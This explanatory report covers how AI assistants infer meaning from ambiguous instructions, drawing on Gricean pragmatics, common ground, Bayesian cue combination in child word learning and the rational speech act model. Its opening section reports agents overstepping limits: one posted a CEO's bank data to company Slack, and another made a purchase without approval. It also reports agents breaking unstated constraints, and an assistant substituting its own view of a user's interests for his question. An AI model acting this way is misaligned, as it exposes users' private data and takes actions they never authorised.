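# Inferring what people mean by ambiguous instructions and feedback to AI systems

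## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

People give AI systems tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unspecified. A request can fit several actions, and a complaint about the result can fit several mistakes. The system has to choose one reading, ask which one the person meant, or hold off on acting. Human listeners constantly face the same problem, and the ideas for describing how they handle it come mostly from philosophy and psychology. In this report, the *assistant* is the AI system that receives an instruction or feedback and must act on it. The *user* is the person who gives it a task. An *overseer* is a person who grades, corrects or sets rules for the assistant, in training or in use.

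A case reported in October 2026 shows how inferring what people mean can go wrong. In a report that Mint ran, Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal described two personal agents (assistants that break a job into steps and carry them out with software tools) that Shane Mac, who runs XMTP Labs, had on SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. One agent, "Personal CFO", could read Mac's bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee alerted Mac to a message in the team's Slack that showed his account balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. According to Bindley, the agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly".

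Other accounts suggest a less simple cause. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relies on the German site t3n, reports that Mac had wanted a monthly summary for himself alone and wrote that nobody had prompted the post. In this account, the two agents could exchange messages, and the one with Slack access took the title "CFO" as a reason to post in the executives' channel, where the figures stayed up for about two hours. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. A misread instruction may therefore not have been the only problem. But Mac told Bindley that he thought he had kept personal and work matters separate, and in every account the agents failed to act on that separation.

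### Four things that can be unclear

The confusion of chat groups concerns a *referent*, the particular thing that a word or phrase picks out. In another of Bindley's examples, Shalini Dinesh let Meta's assistant Muse keep the guest list for her son's birthday party, and Muse merged two children with the same first name into one. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, includes a shopping task that calls for a black lamp when several are on sale. The annotation for that run attributes the failure to the user, which seems fair because "black lamp" doesn't specify which one.

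It can also be unclear what the task includes. Annica Benning, another of Bindley's interviewees, had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent to show her some alternatives. It bought her a bikini. Looking for a thing and buying it are different tasks, and a request for alternatives covers only the looking. (Misreading may not be the full explanation here either. Benning says that the agent sent her an approval link, that she never approved, and that the purchase went through because she was paying with store credit, which the approval step did not cover.)

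Requests also have unstated limits. On a trip to New York, Benning had the same agent handle her dinner reservations, and it booked a table for a night when she already had plans, even though it had information about those plans. Hardly anyone who asks for a dinner reservation adds "but not when I am busy", because a human helper would take that for granted.

Feedback can be just as unclear as a request. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into "the Henderson account" before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis, and the manager replies that this is not what was needed but cannot say whether the problem is the topic, the format or the length. Over two further exchanges, the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for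 a meeting. The paper classifies this as a different failure from ordinary ambiguity, because the manager had no settled intention that better wording could have expressed. Such cases are difficult for any method that tries to recover what a person meant.

A message is *ambiguous* when it is open to two or more definite readings, and *underspecified* when it lacks a detail that the task needs. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, makes nearly the same distinction. It calls a request ambiguous if it has several readings, each with its own complete answer, and underspecified if nobody can carry it out without getting the missing information.

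The kinds of gap also cause different problems. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software around a model that feeds it information and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context, meaning uncertainty about which files, sources or other things to use, mostly added work, with each run using about 66,600 extra tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

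The evaluators held every run to the full set of constraints, including ones the request no longer mentioned, so the drop in that last figure shows how much the agents depended on someone spelling out the limits, not that they defied limits they knew. The goal figure is somewhat harsh, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that stopped to ask counted as incomplete. The contrast is still worrying, because a user can see that a task is unfinished, but a finished task that broke an unstated limit looks like a success until somebody finds the damage. Mac found his only because an employee wrote to him.

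### Words, intent and interests

"What the person wants" can refer to at least three things. The first is the literal content of the message, which is what its words conventionally mean once the listener has worked out what they refer to. The second is the person's *intent*, which is what they wanted to bring about or convey by the message. The third is the person's wider interests, which the message may serve badly even when the listener understands it perfectly.

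What a person literally says can differ from what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* uses the example "Could you close the door?" A listener who says "Yes" and stays seated has answered the literal question but missed the request.

The gap between intent and interests causes more argument. Bindley also spoke to Jesse Levey, a company founder with three children whose activities were spread over dozens of apps. Levey asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whether there was a more powerful agent that could handle their schedules. Taken literally, this is a yes-or-no question, but he presumably wanted a recommendation. Claude suggested that he hire a part-time human "household manager" and warned that an AI version would take months of his attention to build. This may well have been good advice, but it addressed a question he had not asked, which was whether an AI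 agent was the right tool at all. Levey is a much better authority on what he meant than on what would be best for him, so an assistant that acts on a guess about his interests cannot rely on the easiest check, which is asking him.

### The cooperative speaker

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of how listeners get from words to intent. Listeners assume that speakers follow the Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice sorted the principle's more specific rules, the maxims, into four categories. Under Quantity, speakers give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they say only what they believe and have evidence for. Under Relation, they say what is relevant, and under Manner, they are clear, brief and orderly.

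Listeners rely on the assumption when the literal meaning of a remark isn't enough to explain why it was made. A driver stands beside a stranded car and says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the reply only gives the location of a building. It would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had nothing to sell. The driver has no reason to think the passer-by is being irrelevant, so he concludes that the garage is, or at least may be, open. Grice's term for what a speaker conveys this way without saying it is an *implicature*.

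A listener can use the same reasoning to learn from a message that says too little. Grice imagines someone planning a holiday who asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows that the listener needs more than this, so if he is cooperating, he most likely does not know the town. An assistant can reason similarly about a vague instruction. Either the user thinks the missing detail is obvious, or the user does not have it. The two cases call for different responses, and the assistant cannot tell them apart from the wording alone.

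Grice wrote his maxims as if conversation were only for exchanging information, but he said that this was too narrow and that the scheme had to cover directing other people's actions. His analogies already cover this, as when someone mending a car needs four screws and expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Grice was unsure why a listener should assume any of this. People do behave this way out of habit, but he wanted to show that it was also reasonable, since anyone who cares about informing or influencing others has an interest in conversations that work. Davies (2000) argues that linguists have overemphasized the word "cooperation" and that Grice's account rests on rationality. In Grice's example, two people mending a car share the immediate aim of getting it going, though each may be planning to drive off and strand the other. If Davies is right, an assistant doesn't have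 to assume that the speaker has goodwill, only that the speaker chose the words sensibly to get something across. A well-meaning user or overseer can still fail to do that when hurried or tired.

Grice's account is also not enough for an assistant that has to act. He noted that several explanations, possibly an open list of them, may each make sense of a remark, and that what the speaker conveyed is then just as indeterminate. A human listener can often tolerate that, but an assistant about to delete files needs to know which explanation is most probable, and by how much.

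### Common ground

Grice's list of what a listener draws on includes the meanings of the words, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that speaker and listener both have all of this available and both know or assume that they do. Their *common ground* is what they both know and know that they share. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to Grice's lectures.

Information is common ground only if people know that they share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she instead sends one email to both, her visit becomes common ground between them. Pronouns rely on common ground, so "She did it" makes sense only when speaker and listener can both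 take it as settled who "she" is and what "it" was.

Spelling out what it means for information to be shared leads to a regress. Two people who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon must each expect the meeting, each believe that they both expect it, each believe that they both believe that, and so on. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts 30 propositions after four steps and concludes that nobody works through such a list mentally. He finds the philosopher David Lewis's idea more plausible, that common ground rests on some basis, such as a spoken agreement. Each person has information that the basis holds, and the basis indicates to each of them that the meeting is on and that the other has the same evidence. An assistant can therefore check what event, if any, made a piece of information shared.

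Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from two people's shared experiences, from communal common ground, which they share as members of a profession, a city or a language community. He thinks that chatbots have little of either, because they have no biography and "English speakers" is the only community that an English-speaking chatbot shares with people. The point about biography is somewhat weaker for an agent with months of access to someone's email and calendar. But most of what the agent has is like Betty's separate emails. The user has the same information but may not know that the agent has it, in which case they can't have relied on it when choosing their words. Clark also stresses that people repair common ground as they go, by querying a phrase or saying "yeah" until both sides think they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand. An assistant that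 acts on its first reading without checking it skips this step.

### Weighing the readings

Bayes' rule supplies the weights that Grice's account leaves out. Let *m* be the message and *r* one possible reading of it. The *prior*, P(*r*), is how probable the reading is before the message is taken into account. The *likelihood*, P(*m* | *r*), is how probable it is that a person who meant *r* would have said *m*. The *posterior*, P(*r* | *m*), is how probable the reading is once the listener has combined the two:

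$$P(r \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(m \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Each reading's probability given the message is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the readings under consideration, so that the probabilities add up to one. The message *m* can be a sentence, a rating, a correction or an action.

The words "black lamp" rule out the white lamps but don't help choose among the black ones. A customer who wanted any one of the black lamps would have been about equally likely to write "black lamp", so the likelihoods roughly cancel, and the posterior among the black lamps depends only on the prior. Choosing among them requires other information, such as what the customer bought last month.

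Grice's maxims affect the likelihood because they are claims about what a sensible speaker would say. Common ground affects both terms, since an earlier conversation makes some readings more probable in advance and changes what a speaker needs to spell out. The formula has two weak points. The sum includes only readings that somebody thought of, so a reading left out can never be chosen. The rule also assumes that the person meant some particular *r*, which was not true in the example of the manager and the Henderson account.

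### "Delete the old drafts"

Take an invented example. A user and an assistant both have access to a shared folder of documents, and they have just been discussing a grant report. The user then says, "Delete the old drafts." At least three readings are open:

- **Reading A:** the drafts of the grant report just discussed.
- **Reading B:** every draft written before this year.
- **Reading C:** every draft except the newest version of each document.

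The sentence is ambiguous, and the choice of reading determines which files are deleted. Suppose the folder holds a single draft of some other document, written two years ago. Only B calls for deleting it. If a third document has a draft from earlier this year with a newer version beside it, only C calls for deleting the earlier draft. A calls for deleting the newest version of the grant report, while C calls for keeping it.

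The example shows the other kinds of unclarity too. "Delete" might mean moving files to a recycling bin or erasing them permanently. The folder is shared, and the user has not said whether the assistant may delete drafts that belong to colleagues. If the assistant acts on one reading and the user answers "No, not like that", the user may be objecting to the choice of files, the permanent erasure or the deletion of colleagues' work. Following the user's intent could also harm their interests, if they fully intend to delete an old draft that they will badly need next month.

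A human assistant who had heard the conversation about the grant report would probably favour A without noticing any problem. How strongly to favour it, and whether to ask first, depends on how people choose their words and on how bad a mistake would be. The theories behind such judgments describe conversations between people, who mostly have a good deal in common and can see when the other is puzzled. How well can methods that describe human listeners recover what users and overseers mean when the listener is an AI system?

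## How human listeners identify what a speaker is referring to

A child learning its first words has to work out what people are referring to without much help from the words. Early word learning is therefore a good place to study the other evidence listeners use, such as where the speaker is looking and what the last sentence was about. An AI assistant has an easier task in one respect, because it can already understand the word "drafts" and only has to work out which drafts the user means. But the child and the assistant both have to choose among possible referents on incomplete evidence, and researchers have measured how good that evidence is when mothers talk to small children.

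### Learning words by comparing situations

One way to learn a word is to compare the occasions on which people say it. A child who hears "pig" when a pig and a ball are in view, and again when a pig and a shoe are in view, can notice that only the pig was there both times. Psychologists call this *cross-situational word learning*. *Social cues modulate the representations underlying cross-situational learning* (MacDonald, Yurovsky and Frank, 2017) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds learned three new words this way, from ten exposures that were each ambiguous on their own.

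How much comparing a child has to do depends on how ambiguous everyday naming is. Researchers estimate this by showing adults clips of parents with their children and asking them to guess what the parent was talking about. In one study that MacDonald and colleagues cite, viewers were right less than a third of the time on about 90% of the clips. In another study, viewers were right more than 90% of the time on about 30% of the clips. The second study used only moments when the parent named something present, while the first sampled any utterance with a concrete noun, which could explain much of the difference.

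Listeners can't work out which of two objects a word refers to by comparing situations if the objects always appear together. Frank, Tenenbaum and Fernald (2013), in *Social and discourse contributions to the determination of reference*, analysed 24 filmed play sessions between American mothers and children in three groups, aged roughly 6, 12 and 18 months. Observers visited the families at home, gave each mother pairs of toys (a stuffed dog and pig, a wooden car and truck, a brush and a box) and asked her to play as she normally would. For each of about 5,000 utterances, coders noted which toys the child could see, what the mother was looking at, holding or pointing to, what the child was looking at or holding, and which object, if any, the mother was talking about.

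Word-object co-occurrence was almost useless for telling the paired toys apart. Mothers said "pig" almost exactly as often with the dog in view as with the pig in view. Frank and colleagues thought the very slight tendency towards the right toy was far too weak for even the most sensitive statistical learner. They had expected some ambiguity because the toys came in pairs, so the result doesn't show that co-occurrence is this uninformative in ordinary life.

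The coders, though, rarely disagreed about which toy the mother meant. Their agreement was .83 on a scale that corrects for lucky guesses, where 1 is perfect. Frank and colleagues took this as a sign that the mothers were careful to avoid ambiguity. That seems a little generous, because the coders knew English and counted an utterance as being about the pig if it contained the pig's name or a pronoun for it. A child who doesn't yet know "pig" cannot apply that rule and has to rely on what the mother does.

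### How much each cue reveals

Frank and colleagues scored every cue in two ways. *Precision* is how often the cue was right, such as how often the mother was talking about a toy when she looked at it. *Recall* is the share of her references to toys that the cue identified, such as how often she was looking at a toy when she talked about it.

| Cue | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's eyes | .55 | .36 |
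| Mother's hands | .42 | .49 |
| Mother's pointing | .78 | .10 |
| Child's eyes | .49 | .62 |
| Child's hands | .43 | .41 |
| Same object as in the previous utterance | .53 | .52 |

Pointing was the only cue that was right well over half the time, but mothers pointed during only a tenth of their references. The other cues were right about half the time. The figures for gaze are the least certain, since two coders watching the same video often disagreed about where the mother was looking (.47 on the agreement scale). Coding errors may have made gaze look less informative in the table than it is. It may also be that much of people's looking has nothing to do with what they are saying.

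The last row shows the results of simply guessing that the mother is still talking about whatever she was talking about a moment ago. This did about as well as the best of the other cues. To compare the pattern with chance, Frank and colleagues shuffled the order of the references 10,000 times for each mother and child, and found that repeated reference was on average 1.8 times as likely as it would be by chance. Usually only two toys were in view, so many repeats would happen by chance alone, and the advantage could well be larger in a more cluttered room. The advantage faded as the conversation went on, steeply over the first few utterances and slowly after that.

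The continuity score, however, assumes that the child knows what the previous utterance was about, which is what the child is trying to find out. A listener who gets one referent wrong and then relies on continuity will carry the mistake into the next utterance. Pointing may help, because mothers of children in the two younger groups pointed more at the start of a stretch of talk about a toy than later on. A child who notices the gesture therefore has a good guess for the next several utterances as well.

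Pointing also indicates what a speaker means more reliably than a hand that happens to be near an object. In *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* (Pomiechowska and Csibra, 2022), infants saw a hand either point at or grasp one of two unfamiliar objects, then heard a made-up word. They linked the word to the object after pointing, but after grasping they did so only if an earlier signal had shown that the action was meant as communication. Both actions draw the eye to the same object, so they should have worked equally well if infants simply linked words to whatever they were looking at. The samples were small (16 infants in the first experiment), but the result fits the play sessions, where a mother's pointing indicated the toy she meant far more often than her hand on a toy did. People pick things up for many reasons, but they nearly always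 point to show somebody something.

### Combining the cues

Since no single cue was good enough, Frank and colleagues combined them with a *naive Bayes* formula. It is Bayes' rule with several pieces of evidence in place of one message. For an object *o* and cues *c*₁ to *c*ₙ:

$$P(o \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(o)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid o)$$

The prior P(*o*) is how often the mother talks about the object in general, each P(*cᵢ* | *o*) is the likelihood of one cue, and *Z* is the total over all the objects.

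An illustrative case shows how this works. A dog and a pig are in view, and before any evidence each has a probability of .5. The mother is looking at the pig, which has probability .4 if she means the pig and .2 if she means the dog. Her previous utterance was about the dog, which has probability .3 if she now means the pig and .6 if she means the dog. The products are:

- Pig: .5 × .4 × .3 = .06
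- Dog: .5 × .2 × .6 = .06

Gaze favours the pig by two to one and continuity favours the dog by two to one, so they cancel and the listener is back at .5 for each. Now suppose the speaker points at the pig, which she does with probability .10 when she means the pig and .02 when she means the dog. The products become .006 and .0012, and the pig's share is .006 / .0072, or about .83.

Both pointing probabilities are small because mothers seldom point. This doesn't weaken the cue, since only the ratio between the likelihoods matters, and here it is five to one. But because pointing is rare, a listener learns little when the mother does not point at the pig. The probability that she doesn't point at it is .90 if she means the pig and .98 if she means the dog, so the probability that she means the pig falls only from .50 to about .48.

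Frank and colleagues fitted the formula to the real data separately for each mother and child, then tested it on utterances they had set aside. The formula did poorly when it used only which toys the child could see. Adding either the mother's cues (eyes, hands and pointing) or the child's attention nearly doubled the accuracy, and adding continuity helped almost as much. Using any two of these three sources worked better than using one, but adding the third gave no further improvement. With all of this information, the formula picked the right referent 61.5% of the time.

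That figure covers only utterances that had a referent. Depending on the age group, between 40 and 50% of what the mothers said was not about any of the toys, and a real listener would have to notice that too. The figure also measures how much information the cues contain, not how children use it. The formula's likelihoods came from utterances that coders had labeled with the right answer, and a child gets no such labels. Frank and colleagues mention a later model, by Johnson, Demuth and Frank, that learned how much weight to give each cue while it was learning the words, without being given the answers. It identified referents well, though its word learning was still far from perfect.

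### Evidence that overlaps

The third source added nothing because the sources overlapped. Mothers and children often look at the same toy, and Frank and colleagues suggest that the child's attention tends to linger on whatever the conversation was about. The naive Bayes formula is "naive" because it treats the cues as independent for any given object, so it counts the child's gaze as new evidence even when the child is only following the mother's.

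This can make a listener too confident. In the dog and pig case, suppose the mother always looks at what she points at. Once she has pointed at the pig, her gaze adds no information, because she would be looking there whichever toy she meant. The correct products leave gaze out, giving .5 × .3 × .10 = .015 for the pig and .5 × .6 × .02 = .006 for the dog. The pig's probability is then about .71, not the .83 from the naive calculation, which counted one act twice. In general, the listener should multiply by the probability of the second cue given the object *and* the first cue.

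How much this matters depends on what the listener needs. Frank and colleagues also tried methods that don't assume independence, and those picked the right toy about equally often. Overlap may therefore have had little effect on which toy was judged most likely, but the probability assigned to that toy can still be very wrong. That error hardly matters for a child guessing at a word, but it could matter a lot for an assistant that deletes files when it is sure enough and asks when it isn't. Suppose a user says "Delete the old drafts" after a conversation about the grant report, which is also open on their screen. The open report may add little to the conversation as evidence for reading A, the drafts of the grant report, because somebody who has just been discussing a report is likely to have it open whatever they want deleted.

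### Do children combine evidence like this?

In *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words*, Bohn, Tessler and colleagues (2021) predicted what children would choose in a tablet game, then collected their choices. In the game, a cartoon animal such as a frog stands between two tables, one with an object on it and one empty. The frog remarks on what it sees and leaves. While it is away, a second object appears on the empty table. The frog comes back, says "Oh cool", and asks for one of the objects using a made-up word such as "wug". One object is something with a name, such as a duck, and the other is an invented shape. The child taps the object the frog seems to want.

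The child can infer that "wug" probably means the other object, because a frog that wanted the duck would have said "duck". Psychologists call this a *mutual exclusivity* inference. It depends on the child knowing the word "duck", so it is much weaker when the other object is a chess pawn, which few small children can name. Children also expect people to talk about what is new to them, and the frog has seen one of the objects before. Both cues favoured the invented shape in the half of the conditions where it was the new object, but they conflicted in the other half, where the duck was new.

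Bohn and colleagues' model also uses Bayes' rule, with the made-up word as the message. The prior is determined by what the frog has and hasn't seen. The likelihood depends on the child's vocabulary and on how strongly the child expects speakers to choose informative words. The model has separate equations for that expectation.

Bohn and colleagues estimated these quantities from 148 children, 90 of whom played a version that tested only vocabulary and the mutual exclusivity inference, while the other 58 played one that tested only what was new to the speaker. They then used the estimates, without further adjustment, to predict what 220 other children aged two to four would do in 24 conditions (12 familiar objects, each in the matching and the conflicting arrangement). The predictions accounted for 79% of the variance in the children's average choices, which is impressive because the model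 had not been fitted to any data from children handling both kinds of evidence at once.

Bohn and colleagues also tried simpler explanations. Perhaps children, faced with too much to think about, just ignore something. So they built one model that ignored what was new to the speaker, another that ignored whether the child knew the particular word, and a third that ignored the speaker's choice of word altogether. All of them did much worse. The children's choices were at least 10³⁵ times more probable under the full model than under any of these. (Numbers like this come from multiplying over thousands of choices. They show that the full model beats those rivals, and they don't show that it is right.)

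A more serious rival model used all the evidence, but had the child draw one conclusion from the word and another from what is new to the frog, then take a weighted average of the two. Two independent reasons for the same conclusion should leave a listener surer than either would alone, and an average cannot do that. Suppose, for illustration, that the word alone would make the invented shape 70% probable, and so would its newness. Any weighted average of the two is still 70%. Multiplying them, as Bayes' rule requires, gives .49 for the shape against .09 for the alternative, which makes the shape about 84% probable.

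Children's choices were closer to the product than to the average. Bohn and colleagues could not estimate the averaging model's weight from the earlier experiments, so they fitted both models to all of the data to make the comparison fair. The averaging model explained 78% of the variance and the full model 87%. Letting the weight change with age did not improve the fit. Bohn and colleagues think older children do better because they know more words and are more sensitive to each kind of evidence, but that they combine the evidence in the same way as younger children.

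The findings call for some caution because the children all came from one museum in San José, mostly from well-educated families, and had only two objects to choose between. Bohn and colleagues also concede that their model does not distinguish what the speaker and child share from other things that might make an object stand out. For example, a child might choose an object because it is new and shiny, without knowing what the frog knows.

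A group of children may seem to weigh both the word and what is new even if each child attends to only one of them. Bohn, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Individual Differences in Children's Information Integration During Pragmatic Word Learning*, therefore tested 60 German children individually. Each child did separate tasks that measured vocabulary, expectations about speakers and attention to what was new, and then played the combined game. The full model predicted 72% of the individual choices, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that ignored the shared history predicted 61%, and one that ignored the speaker's choice of word predicted 60%. This is decent support for the claim that children combine the evidence, but for 38% of the children the model without shared history fitted at least as well as the full one, though often by a small margin. The claim is true of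 most children in this game, but probably not all of them.

In the play sessions, the best guess was that the mother was still talking about the same toy, whereas in the frog game it was that the frog meant the object it had *not* seen before. Both guesses make sense, because the mother is continuing a conversation, while the frog has been away, comes back, sounds surprised and uses an unfamiliar word. So no fixed likelihood that a speaker means the previous topic applies in every situation. In the drafts example, continuity is good evidence for reading A if the user says "Delete the old drafts" straight after talking about the grant report, but much weaker evidence if the user says it the next morning, on opening the folder and finding it full.

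### How adults hold on to alternatives

Adults keep more possible meanings of a word in mind when they are less certain what the speaker is referring to. MacDonald and colleagues showed 1,438 people online sets of two to eight unfamiliar objects, along with a made-up word and a drawn face. For some participants the face looked straight ahead, and for others it looked at one of the objects, which those participants then chose 84% of the time. The word later appeared with a new set of objects, which included either the object the participant had chosen before or one they had passed over. Participants who had seen the face look at an object remembered fewer of the passed-over objects. When MacDonald and colleagues made the gaze less reliable, participants remembered more of them.

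This is a reasonable way to use limited memory, but a listener who was confident and wrong has less information for correcting the mistake after discovering it.

Trice, Saratsli and colleagues (2026) found in *Pragmatics and Social Cognition in Learning and Remembering Words* that adults remembered a new word better after about ten minutes if they had needed to infer its meaning than if there had been only one object it could refer to. The advantage shrank when they had just done another task that required social reasoning, but not when they had just done a self-control task with similar demands on attention. This suggests working out what a word refers to draws on the same abilities people use to think about other minds, and not only on general concentration.

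### Forgetting what the speaker can see

Listeners also make mistakes that the probability calculation would rule out. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, sat two people on opposite sides of a set of shelves with 16 slots. One, the "director", secretly worked for the experimenters and told the other, the participant, which objects to move. Some slots had closed backs, so only the participant could see what was in them. In one arrangement there were three candles, and only the participant could see the smallest. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see.

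Participants knew that the director couldn't see into the closed slots, and had even played the director's part for one practice round. When a hidden object fit the director's instruction, they still reached for it in 23% of trials and moved it in 17%. When the hidden slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. A hidden candle also raised the median time before participants settled on the right object from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Participants might have lost track of what the director could see, so Keysar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 new people, who put the objects into the closed slots themselves. They still reached for or grabbed the hidden object 20% of the time.

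A director who has never seen a candle can't be asking for it, so its prior should be close to zero, and multiplying by that prior leaves very little, however well the words fit. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes use an *egocentric heuristic*, in which they consider whatever fits the words from their own point of view and then use what they know about the speaker to correct themselves, if they do so in time. Their results left open whether that knowledge also has some effect from the start. In the second experiment, participants looked mostly at the shared objects just before the instruction came, which suggests that it does.

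They also thought the habit usually serves listeners well, because it takes little effort, speakers mostly choose words that suit their listeners, and a partner can object when something goes wrong. Similarly, in the play sessions, a child who assumed its mother was talking about whatever the child was looking at would have done about as well as with any other single cue.

Other researchers soon challenged the idea that listeners consider the speaker's perspective late. In *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction*, Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher (2026) review several studies which found that listeners consider it early. They report that researchers now generally accept that the use of perspective depends on the context, the task, the listener's culture and how much else the listener has to think about. Even preschoolers can use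 a speaker's perspective. Bohn and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which children faced a shelf with two glasses, one of which the speaker couldn't see, and used her view to work out which one she wanted.

The candle trial is a particularly hard test because the hidden candle is the smallest of the three. It fits the words "small candle" better than the intended candle does, so the listener has to reject the object that best matches the words.

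More recent theories treat perspective-taking as a matter of degree. In the account that Brilmayer and colleagues describe, listeners combine what they know with what they think the speaker knows, giving some weight to each. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* sets out a related model in which the listener reasons about the speaker's meaning and point of view together, without first settling on one point of view. If this is right, a glance at the hidden candle may not be a mistake, since the listener could be checking whether the director can see it. The trials in which people picked up the candle and moved it are harder to explain this way.

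Sometimes listeners are also right to consider what only they know. According to *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations*, people are particularly likely to do this when somebody asks them a question. This makes sense, because people mostly ask about things they don't know.

Brilmayer and colleagues ran a new version of the task with 26 German speakers, recording their eye movements and brain activity. The shelf held two single objects and two pairs of identical ones, with one of each pair hidden from the director. This time the participants rarely looked at the hidden twins. Their brains still responded more strongly when the target had a hidden twin, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater demands on attention. Ignoring the hidden object therefore seems to take some effort even for people who barely look at it.

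The new version was much easier than the original. Participants only had to notice whether an object was in a closed slot, without comparing sizes. The experimenters reminded them that they could see more than the director, and they had plenty of practice because every object moved ten times in each of four rounds. An earlier experiment by Richter, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Common Ground Information Affects Reference Resolution*, used objects in three sizes, as in the candle trial, and people were slower and looked more at the hidden objects. These results suggest that listeners can set their private knowledge aside when the task makes it easy, but have more trouble when something the speaker can't see fits the words better.

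An assistant with broad access, like the participant, can often see things the speaker can't. A search of the shared folder for "old drafts" might turn up an archive that the user has never opened, full of files whose names match the request. The user can't have meant those files in particular, though a user who wanted every old draft gone might be glad to include them. Keysar and colleagues' case for egocentric listening depends on speakers fitting their words to what the listener can see, which a user often doesn't know. Speakers are biased too. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* notes that people who know something their partner doesn't tend to assume the partner knows it. A user who thinks it's obvious which drafts are old may not specify them.

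## Modelling how speakers choose their words

Children in the frog game took into account what else the frog could have said. An assistant can reason about a user's instruction in the same way, but it needs a *speaker model*, which is an assumption about how likely people are to choose one wording over another. These probabilities supply the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The best-known speaker model is the *rational speech act model*, in which speakers choose words based on how well a listener would understand them. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced its basic form, and the frog-game predictions came from a version of it.

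### The model in three steps

Speakers think about listeners, who think about speakers, and in principle this never ends. The model stops the regress by starting from an imaginary listener who takes words literally and doesn't think about the speaker. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model from there in three steps. As before, *m* is the message and *r* is a possible reading of it.

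The *literal listener* rules out whatever the words don't fit:

$$L_0(r \mid m) \propto T(m, r)\,P(r)$$

*T*(*m*, *r*) is 1 if the message is true of the reading and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener computes the right-hand side for every reading and divides each result by the total. Modellers usually give this listener equal priors, so it splits its belief evenly among the readings that fit.

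The *speaker* prefers messages that would lead the literal listener to the right reading:

$$S_1(m \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(r \mid m) - C(m)]\big)$$

*C*(*m*) is the cost of the message, meaning the effort of producing it. The parameter α (alpha) sets how strongly the speaker favours informative messages that take little effort. If all messages take the same effort, the formula reduces to *L*₀(*r* | *m*) raised to the power α. A speaker with an α of 0 picks at random among the messages that fit, and one with a very high α nearly always picks the most informative.

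The *pragmatic listener* then applies Bayes' rule, with the speaker's choice probabilities as the likelihood:

$$L_1(r \mid m) \propto S_1(m \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Scontras and colleagues point out that the speaker formula quantifies three of Grice's four categories. The speaker never says anything false (Quality), prefers messages that fit fewer readings (Quantity) and prefers messages that take less effort (Manner). In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank add the fourth, Relation, by counting only information relevant to the topic of conversation.

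### Working out "blue"

The standard case has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and may use only one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The listener hears "blue".

When the literal listener hears "blue", it gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of .5 each, because the word fits both. "Square" also fits two objects, so each would get .5. "Circle" fits only the blue circle, which would get a probability of 1.

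Now take the speaker, with α at 1 and no costs:

- A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" (.5) or "square" (.5), and so says "blue" with probability .5 / (.5 + .5) = .50.
- A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue" (.5) or "circle" (1), and so says "blue" with probability .5 / (.5 + 1) = .33.
- A speaker who means the green square never says "blue".

With equal priors, the pragmatic listener only has to compare these likelihoods. The blue square gets .50 / (.50 + .33) = .60, and the blue circle gets the other .40. The word fits both objects equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available.

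If α is 4, the speaker's values are raised to the fourth power, so .5 becomes .0625 and 1 stays at 1. A speaker who means the square still says "blue" half the time, since the two options are equally good. A speaker who means the circle says it with probability .0625 / (.0625 + 1) = .059. The probability that "blue" refers to the blue square is now .50 / (.50 + .059) = .89.

The prior can reverse this conclusion. With α at 1, the circle is the better guess if its prior probability is more than 1.5 times the square's. With α at 4, that probability must be more than 8.5 times the square's.

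### Do people reason like this?

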